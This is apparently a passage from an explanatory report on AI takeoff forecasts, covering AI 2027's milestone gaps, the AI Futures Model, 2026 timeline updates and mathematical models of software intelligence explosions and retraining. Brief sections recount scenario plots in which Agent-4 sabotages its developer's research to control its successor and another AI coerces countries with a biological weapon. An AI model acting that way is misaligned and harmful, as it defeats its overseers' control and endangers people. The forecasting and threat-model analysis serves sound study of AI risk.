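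The calculation starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it does not cover the 13 months before Agent-2 or the two months before Agent-3, which is the shortest interval the story specifies. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* separately estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland revised that forecast a month after publication in response to feedback, which made his expected date somewhat later.

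Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, that the forecast of computing power was ready early and went straight into the scenario. The takeoff forecast came later and influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the authors used it mainly to explain their reasoning, because changing the speed of events would have meant rewriting much of the story. They chose 2027 because it was roughly the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they began writing, though his median had moved later by the time they published. Scott Alexander, another author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

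AI 2027 says the events it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which would put the gap between Agent-3 and Agent-4 anywhere from about five weeks to two and a half years.

### How many generations fit between milestones

In AI 2027, each named system roughly matches one milestone, with Agent-3 as the superhuman coder and Agent-4 as the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This makes the story easy to follow, but each name covers a lot of change. With Agent-3, for example, OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 4 to 25.

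A forecaster can convert a gap between milestones into a number of generations only by assuming either how long each generation takes or how much it improves on the one before. The table applies one assumption of each kind to the calculated gaps. The middle column uses three months per generation, the length that Forethought gave for a training run in 2025. The columns to its right count a new generation each time AI completes as much research as humans alone would have done in a year.

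| Gap | Length | Generations at three months each | Generations at one human-only year each | Average interval in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4.2 months | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5 weeks |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 3.6 months | 1.2 | 19 | 6 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 1.9 months | 0.6 | 95 | 15 hours |
| **Total** | **9.7 months** | **3.2** | **117.5** | **2.5 days** |

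The same forecast can therefore imply three generations or more than a hundred. If every generation takes three months, the last gap is too short for the superintelligent researcher to train a successor from scratch, so superintelligence would have to come from updates to an existing model or arrive later than forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not face this problem because they assumed that better algorithms could be "almost immediately applied to train better AIs".

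Subtracting one published date from another can also give the wrong gap. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for fully automated coding and for AI better than top experts at everything were three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was about a year and a quarter. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the later date back. The same effect appears in the takeoff forecast, where the three median gaps add up to less than ten months and would put superintelligence around January 2028, but the median date is April.

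### Other scenarios

OpenBrain's lead over its rivals limits how long it can wait before building each new system. Chinese government spies and hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, has tested it, put it to work and trained it further. DeepCent is then about two months behind, although it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mostly because it has fewer chips. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain responds to signs that Agent-4 is working against it by slowing down and switching to a safer design, but it has only a few months to spare. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write an ending with a longer possible delay but struggled to make the politics realistic.

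Steven Veld, who worked with the group through a research mentoring programme, wrote a scenario in which AI systems from several companies compete for control. Lifland now considers a close race more likely than the one-company lead in AI 2027. He expects companies in such a race to keep their best models to themselves for less time. That would mainly speed up sequences in which successive generations come from different companies.

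*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* differs from *AI 2027* more in how many generations its plot needs. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and sabotages research so that Agent-5 will serve Agent-4's goals, which requires at least one more system. In the other story, as Lifland describes it, an AI uses a biological weapon and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. An AI that can already do this has much less need for a successor, so a takeover could happen quickly even if new generations arrived slowly.

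*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, largely depicts what the group thinks governments should do, so it is a weaker guide to how soon each system would follow another if nobody intervened.

### Objections to the speed of AI 2027

A common objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which a job's overall speedup is limited by the parts that cannot go faster. According to this objection, if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can never become more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can reduce how much of the task researchers need to do. An AI that ran experiments no faster but chose them much better would need fewer experiments for the same result.

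That answer is good for research but weaker for generation times. Better choices can reduce the number of experiments before a training run, but they shorten the run itself only if they lead to methods that need less training.

Other critics argue that computing power drives most AI progress, so extra researchers would soon run out of chips to test their ideas on. Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms have accounted for about half of AI scaling since 2020. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite their survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go about six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their estimates include a shortage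 of chips, which is why a SAR workforce 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous raises the multiplier only to 25. The disagreement is about how severe the shortage would be, and a survey of eight people is too small to settle it.

The most damaging criticism concerned the forecast of when coding would be automated. Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal found problems in the model. Lifland accepted some of their points but rejected titotal's view that such forecasts have little value. The group later found an important error in how the model handled early automation. In the model, AI that doubled researchers' output also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. In reality, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the same AI produces less and less acceleration over time. According to Lifland, the takeoff calculation did not depend on this assumption,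 because it compared people and AI crossing the same gap at the same level of difficulty.

### From named systems to the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both calculations with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates the growth of effective compute and gives dates for a series of milestones. The model does not include Agent-1 or Agent-2. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff. The next is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. The later milestones are a superintelligent AI researcher, superintelligence, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

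The model treats coding and research taste separately because they run into different limits. Lifland recalled in the interview that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold, because the company would still have a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, and could accelerate progress on its own if it improves fast enough. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste, which multiplies research effort by 10^M. The next tenfold gain requires the total stock of past research to multiply by 10^β. If M is greater than β, research effort grows by a larger factor than the required stock, so progress accelerates without extra chips.

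With Lifland's median settings for the new model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, including 17% in which they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. More chips and better coding can make progress faster than taste alone would. Taking other factors into account, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

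The change also delayed the expected start of the fast period. Under comparable settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two years of this delay came from a smaller effect of early automation, including the correction for diminishing returns. The rest came from slower growth in chips and staff, new parameter estimates, and counting the computing power that experiments need.

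### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because the length of programming tasks AI systems could do was growing faster than the group had expected. The group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027.

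The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. A reply from the authors' side noted that the leading AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but the research speed-up matters far more for how soon each system can produce the next. On that measure, the critics had the stronger case at the time.

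By August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported their next forecasts, they had added two ways of dating the automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. On Kokotajlo's estimates, programmers were working twice as fast with AI, the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. After weighing all the evidence, the authors still disagreed considerably:

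| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median for an automated coder | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also changed the assumption that matters most for generation times. The 2025 assumption was that better algorithms could go into use almost at once. The forecasting model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because a company has to train an AI system before it can benefit from most new software. In the forecasting model, this change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

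The November forecast was much more aggressive. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, an acceleration that put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

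| Method | Estimated date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extending the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
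| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress can accelerate without more chips | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Also requiring the simulations to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the model's date later, because the rise from May to November was slower than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

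All the authors now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The agreement between the methods is limited evidence, because several of them rely on the same recent burst of progress at one company. Some could also be too cautious, since the extrapolations of staff reports and of Anthropic's automation leave out any further speed-up from automation itself.

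These dates imply few generations if each one needs a long training run. Even if a SAR arrived in February 2027 and TED-AI in December, the ten months between them would fit only three full three-month cycles. If the SAR arrived in September, only one would fit.

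## Mathematical models of accelerating software progress, and the effect of retraining

The AI Futures Model belongs to a family of models that treat AI research the way economists treat the growth of technology. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, A is the level of software, which covers algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model, and R is the research effort:

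rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or waiting for each other's results. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.25 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 16% each time A doubles.

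With human researchers, growth slows unless companies keep hiring. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily. The situation changes if AI does all the research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so R rises in proportion to A even if nobody buys another chip. Substituting a multiple of A for R gives

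growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the next doubling comes sooner. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The usual measure of this is the returns parameter, r = λ ÷ β, which is above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it slows.

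Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how progress could speed up or slow down, using AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and if the one after takes four and a half papers, four researchers finish it in about five weeks. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. But if the number of papers triples each time, from two to six to eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the number of papers doubles each time, the growth in the workforce exactly offsets the extra work, and the pace stays constant.

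Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, those later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When software and research effort both grow steadily, R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. It follows that

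r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort.

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates of r, including 1.4 for computer vision (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The figures for chess, linear programming and logic solvers are weaker evidence because those programs mostly don't use the neural networks behind today's AI.

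A later analysis found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report its 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies wholly above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe the data as weak and the models as misspecified, and argue that researchers would learn more from targeted experiments.

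The numerator and denominator of r are both uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in training efficiency, including 2.5-fold for frontier pretraining, threefold for pretraining generally and tenfold for all methods together. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as staff numbers at leading companies, these estimates would give an r of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5, respectively. Chips have increased faster than staff, about 3.3-fold a year. If chips were the right measure of effort, the threefold estimate would give an r of only 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues would weight each input by its share of spending, but companies don't publish the figures needed.

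Chan and colleagues add that the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Chips also became more plentiful throughout the period the estimates cover, so some gains that appear to come from researchers may have come from bigger experiments, which would make r lower on a fixed stock of chips. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the two kinds of improvement separately and finds an explosion in 49% of simulations.

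### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues work through an example with averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The pace of progress passes ten times its starting level after about 17 months.

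Much of the speed in the example comes from the high value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make software improve 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make the gain less than double. Economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it accelerates, so two models with the same r can give very different dates.

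Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the duplication explicit and also allow for a shortage of chips for experiments. In their version, research effort combines AI labour L with a fixed stock of chips C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α).

With α at 0.5, ten times the labour gives only about three times the research effort. They define p = λ × α, so p measures how strongly extra parallel labour speeds up progress, and r becomes p ÷ β. The length of each doubling then follows from the one before:

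next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Their median value for p is 0.3. With that value and an r of about 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. If the initial doubling time were again 4.5 months, the pace would take about six years to increase tenfold, rather than 17 months.

Davidson and Houlden do not start from today's pace, however. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They sampled four quantities from these ranges:

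| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when full automation begins | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most methods of estimating the initial speed-up gave values between 10 and 28, but the model uses a median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains. The estimate of the room for improvement is more speculative. It is based on a comparison of the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while learning with an assumed 10²⁸ for training the AI, and on a guess about how far the best possible learner could surpass a brain.

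They reach the median r of 1.2 through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Measured value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes more capable models affordable | 2.8 |
| Post-training, scaffolds and prompts improve as well | 4 |
| The stock of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
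| Easy gains run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the measured one only because large increases and decreases nearly cancel out. If Davidson and Houlden left out the doubling for more capable models and kept everything else, the final value would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. A separate check that counts only efficiency gives an r between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate therefore depends heavily on judgment.

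They also assume that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. This prevents the infinite growth that Jones's equation would otherwise produce. Across their simulations, the chances of compressing a given amount of overall AI progress into a short period are:

| Overall AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
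|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software gains. They roughly estimate that AI 2027's median forecast is faster than about 80% of their simulations. In a variant where AI's contribution grows gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress occurring in one year rises to 32%, partly because that variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

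At the median values, the initial jump contributes far more than the later acceleration. The first doubling takes about 11 days, down from three months before automation. After eight doublings, r has fallen below 1 and the pace is only about 16% faster than at the start. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which amounts to a little over three years of overall progress. By the end of that year, doublings have slowed to about one a month.

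### Where the generations are

Software in these models improves continuously, so, as with the gaps between AI 2027's milestones, the interval between generations depends on how much improvement counts as one. Running Davidson and Houlden's median values forward gives these intervals for three possible definitions:

| Definition of a generation | First interval | Second | Third | Completed in the first year |
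|---|---|---|---|---|
| One software doubling | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days | about 26 |
| Four doublings, a year's worth at the earlier pace | 44 days | 40 days | 40 days | 6 |
| Ten doublings | 103 days | 118 days | 387 days | 2 |

If each generation takes four doublings, the intervals between generations barely shrink before they start to grow, and the sixth lasts about 82 days. With ten doublings per generation, the intervals grow from the start. Generations can therefore arrive further and further apart even in a model where progress accelerates, if each one spans enough doublings to extend into the period of slowing.

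Ten software doublings here are a smaller step than the thousandfold rise in effective compute behind a "GPT-sized" jump. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They assume that training efficiency doubles half as often, so ten of their doublings make training about 32 times more efficient.

None of these intervals includes a separate wait for training. In Chan and colleagues' example, every doubling after the first eight months takes less than three months, so a company that retrained for three months each time could not use each doubling before the next arrived. A modeller has to add training as a separate step to include the limit that Ord derives from the generation time.

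### One extra doubling for shorter training

In a March 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson adds the retraining step. He describes AI progress as a cycle in which AI first improves the software and then a company trains a new system using the improved software. For the cycle to run twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long.

He estimates that the research step becomes twice as fast after about five doublings of software. Developers normally use better methods to train a more capable model in the same time, so training does not speed up by itself. They could instead use a twofold gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which would take half as long on the same chips. Because this uses up one doubling, the pace of the whole cycle doubles after six software doublings instead of five. By then, software is 64 times as efficient, with a factor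 of 32 going into capability and a factor of 2 into shorter training.

If progress would accelerate without retraining, this argument implies that it still accelerates with it, but more slowly. The size of the effect depends on N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one shrinks steadily, the time for an endless series of doublings is

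total time = D ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/N)).

Adding one to N lengthens the total as follows:

| N without retraining | N with retraining | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 20 | 21 | 5% |

Davidson's figure for his central case is about 20%. Retraining matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest, because if the pace of progress doubles each time software efficiency doubles, shortening training runs to keep up would use all of the efficiency gains.

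His central value of five doublings is on the fast side. Davidson and Houlden derive a similar number from an r of 2.5 and a p of 0.3, but their median r of 1.2 gives 20 doublings. Among only the cases in their distribution where progress accelerates, the median r is about 1.9, which gives seven doublings.

Davidson and Houlden tested the extra doubling in their simulations and found almost no difference. The chance of three years' progress within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years' progress was 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining appears to help slightly because they apply the rule in both directions. When progress slows, developers can let training runs become longer again and put the saved efficiency into capability, which makes the slowdown gentler too.

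This test does not show that a company could ignore training time. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time always shrinks by the same factor as research time, and they include its initial length only through their estimate of the starting speed. If that assumption also applied to their initial eightfold speed-up, a 90-day training run would have to shrink to about 11 days by the time AI had taken over the research.

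The steps in Davidson's cycle run one after another, and he treated research as the longer step because frontier models came out one to two years apart in early 2025. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was releasing strong models weeks apart, so that earlier gap is no longer a reliable guide to how long the research step lasts.

If developers don't shorten training, the effect of faster research depends on how the cycle is split between research and training. Suppose a cycle consists of 15 months of research and three of training. Making research ten times as fast would cut the cycle from 18 months to 4.5, a fourfold speed-up. If research had already fallen to three months, the same tenfold increase in research speed would cut the cycle only from six months to 3.3, less than a twofold speed-up.

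Eth and Davidson express the same idea as a series of training runs, each taking a fraction k of the time of the one before. If the first run lasts two months and k is 0.9, the total time never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If k is 0.75, the limit is eight months. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make the next run a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Progress keeps accelerating in this way only if k stays below 1 and r stays above 1. Eth and Davidson accept that using so much of each gain to shorten training might make that impossible.

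The value of k depends on how much each generation improves on the last, which Davidson's argument does not specify. Under his rule, if a generation brings six software doublings, each cycle is half as long as the one before. If it brings three, each cycle is about 71% as long, and if it brings one, about 89%.

### Why the spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, which give a much larger effect than 20%. Both start when a company has just spent 100 days and 10²⁹ operations training an AI that can do all the research, and both assume the company keeps the same chips from then on. With the AI labour available on the first day, software would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times the pace in early 2025.

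Without retraining, all the chips work on better algorithms, and every discovery improves the AI immediately. With retraining, half the chips search for algorithms and the other half keep training the AI, adding to the original run. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but total effective training compute has grown by only 60%, because the new training is still short compared with the first 100 days. Davidson assumes that the AI's productivity rises in proportion to this total, so research accelerates only once enough new training has accumulated.

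He measures the time until capability becomes infinite, which happens because these models have no ceiling. A real AI system would reach some limit earlier. The outcome depends on N and on the length of the first training run:

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
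| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In a separate table for 30-day runs, Davidson defines N differently, as the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research. This is probably a labelling mistake, since the results without retraining are the same in both tables.

His text and figures are also inconsistent for the case with 100-day training. In the text, effective training compute has grown more than threefold after 100 days and a hundredfold after 200, but in the table it has grown 2.5-fold and 13-fold. The table is probably closer to what the spreadsheet produced. Going from threefold to a hundredfold in 100 days would require about five doublings, at a rate that was still rising, and this would become runaway growth well before the sixteenth month.

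With N at 3, retraining triples the total time in the spreadsheet, whereas the one-extra-doubling argument implies an increase of less than a third. Davidson attributes the difference to how long training runs take at the start. In the spreadsheet, software progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast while a training run still takes 100 days. In his other argument, developers shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress was ten times as fast. As this explanation predicts, retraining increases the total time less, about twofold, when the spreadsheet starts with a 30-day run.

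Part of the delay that Davidson attributes to waiting for training must come from dividing the chips. Moving half of them from research to training makes research half as fast from the first day. Even if discoveries still took effect immediately, this would double the total time from five months to ten, the same as the result with a 30-day first training run.

Retraining might slow research less at a real company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company that kept to that share would slow its research much less, although each new model's training would progress more slowly. Davidson did not vary the share in his published results, so it is unclear which division of compute would be fastest.

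Which of Davidson's two estimates is more useful depends on how full automation arrives. If AI takes over research gradually, developers have the time and incentive to shorten their training runs, so the smaller delay is more likely. If a newly trained system suddenly makes research ten times as fast, the company starts with a training process designed for the old pace. Davidson concludes that progress is then unlikely to run its full course in less than ten months, unless the first training run already takes a month or less, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining.

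The spreadsheet does not produce distinct generations either, because its AI keeps learning from where it left off. Ege Erdil, co-author of the work on how data movement limits training, made a version in which a company has to train each new model from scratch. Davidson mentions this version without giving its results. Training from scratch would add a wait, since the company would have to keep using the old model until the new one was good enough to replace it. But the computation lost by starting again would soon matter little, because the spreadsheet's table shows the original run accounting for about a thirteenth of effective training compute after 200 days.

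### Improvement without retraining

Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model need no retraining, so Davidson's spreadsheet that leaves out retraining describes them fairly well. He thinks it may also describe fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson's list of improvements that need no retraining also includes changes to parts of an existing network and, more speculatively, a new kind of AI that people or machines design directly instead of training.

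In 2024, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining were worth as much as tripling training compute each year, about the same as its estimate for better pretraining algorithms. Eth and Davidson infer that counting both kinds of improvement might double r. Davidson and Houlden increase r by a smaller factor, about 1.45, partly because repeated improvements to the same pretrained network may yield diminishing gains.

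Lower running costs are especially valuable to an AI company that is short of chips, because halving the computing power a model needs lets the company immediately run twice as many AI researchers. This is the only kind of improvement in Eth and Davidson's example of AI researchers writing papers. The researchers never become more capable, but their number still grows explosively. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and part comes from small new models that match older large ones but also have to be trained.

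The evidence that r exceeds 1 gives only limited support to an explosion without retraining. The computer vision estimate, on which Davidson and Houlden build their median, measures how much less computation developers need to train a system. A company can benefit from most of those gains only by training a new system. Without retraining, progress would keep accelerating only if the gains that work on existing models had an r above 1 on their own, and nobody has measured that separately for language models.

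Even a limited supply of such gains could shorten the first interval after automation. During a three-month training run, for example, a company can give its AI researchers better tools and run more copies of them, then use what they discover in the following run.

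## How short the generation time can become

Davidson's argument about retraining relies on companies continuing to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. At some point they would have to stop, because even a very fast training run takes some time. This limit matters for the many mathematical models of automated research that predict a singularity, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. In a paper of August 2026, Ord shows that such a curve is possible only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

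### Machines that speed up their own design

Shrinking intervals have been part of forecasts since at least the 1980s. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number, he reasoned, the next halving would take only two. In his equations, c is the size of the research community (with the human community counted as 1), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers:

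rate of change of c = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.1733 × c.

The constant is ln 2 ÷ 4, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, and the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth just over 21. Solomonoff did not expect this to happen literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, but he thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years was very likely.

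Ord gives a simpler version in which each generation of computers is a separate step. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the new computers and work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) modeled computers that produce knowledge, which in turn makes computers more powerful. He tested how the strength of this feedback affects growth. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, for instance because there are also more computers, it reaches infinity in finite time. He had expected growth to stay finite in all cases between these two.

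Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found growth that fell between exponential growth and a singularity. A quantity x that grows at the rate x × (1 + log x) eventually grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every moment. Squaring the bracket produces a singularity. If x starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1 with the bracket squared, but only about 5.6 without.

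In their basic form, the models based on Jones's equation don't allow this intermediate case, because any acceleration leads to infinity in a finite time once AI does all the research. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Only a narrow group of continuous equations produce such growth, but it is the normal case when improvements arrive in separate steps.

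### Why separate steps matter

An AI system's discoveries speed up further research only when a new system puts them to use, whereas in a continuous equation every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1. If the gains instead take effect only at the end of each unit of time, capability at times 1 to 5 is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total.

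To reach infinity by a given date, the loop would therefore have to turn infinitely many times before that date. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth turn of the loop and ΔAₙ the capability gained in that turn. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if,

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

He calls the requirement that the times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter steps. The boundlessness condition requires that the gains have no finite total. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and if the gains have a finite total, capability stays below some limit even after infinitely many turns. When both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level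 before the total time has elapsed.

It is not enough for the generation time to approach zero, because it may do so too slowly. The table compares generations that last 1/n years with generations that last 1/2ⁿ years:

| Generation (n) | Length at 1/n | Time elapsed | Length at 1/2ⁿ | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 3 months | 9 months |
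| 10 | 37 days | 2.9 years | 9 hours | 9 hours short of a year |
| 20 | 18 days | 3.6 years | 30 seconds | 30 seconds short of a year |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 14.4 years | practically zero | practically a year |

The halving sequence fits infinitely many generations into one year. The 1/n sequence also reaches half-minute generations, but only after a million of them, and the total time it takes grows without limit.

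The size of the gains matters surprisingly little to the theorem. Ord compares a strong loop, whose nth turn takes time 1/n and multiplies capability A by 2^A, with a weak one, whose nth turn takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n. Only the weak loop leads to a singularity, but the theorem does not give a date for it. If both loops start with a capability of 1 and a first turn of one year, each completes four turns in a little over two years. By then the strong loop's capability is a number 620 digits long, and the weak loop's is about 3. The strong loop would be much more alarming to live through, since the weak loop's singularity arrives about a century after the start.

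### The floor and the phases that follow

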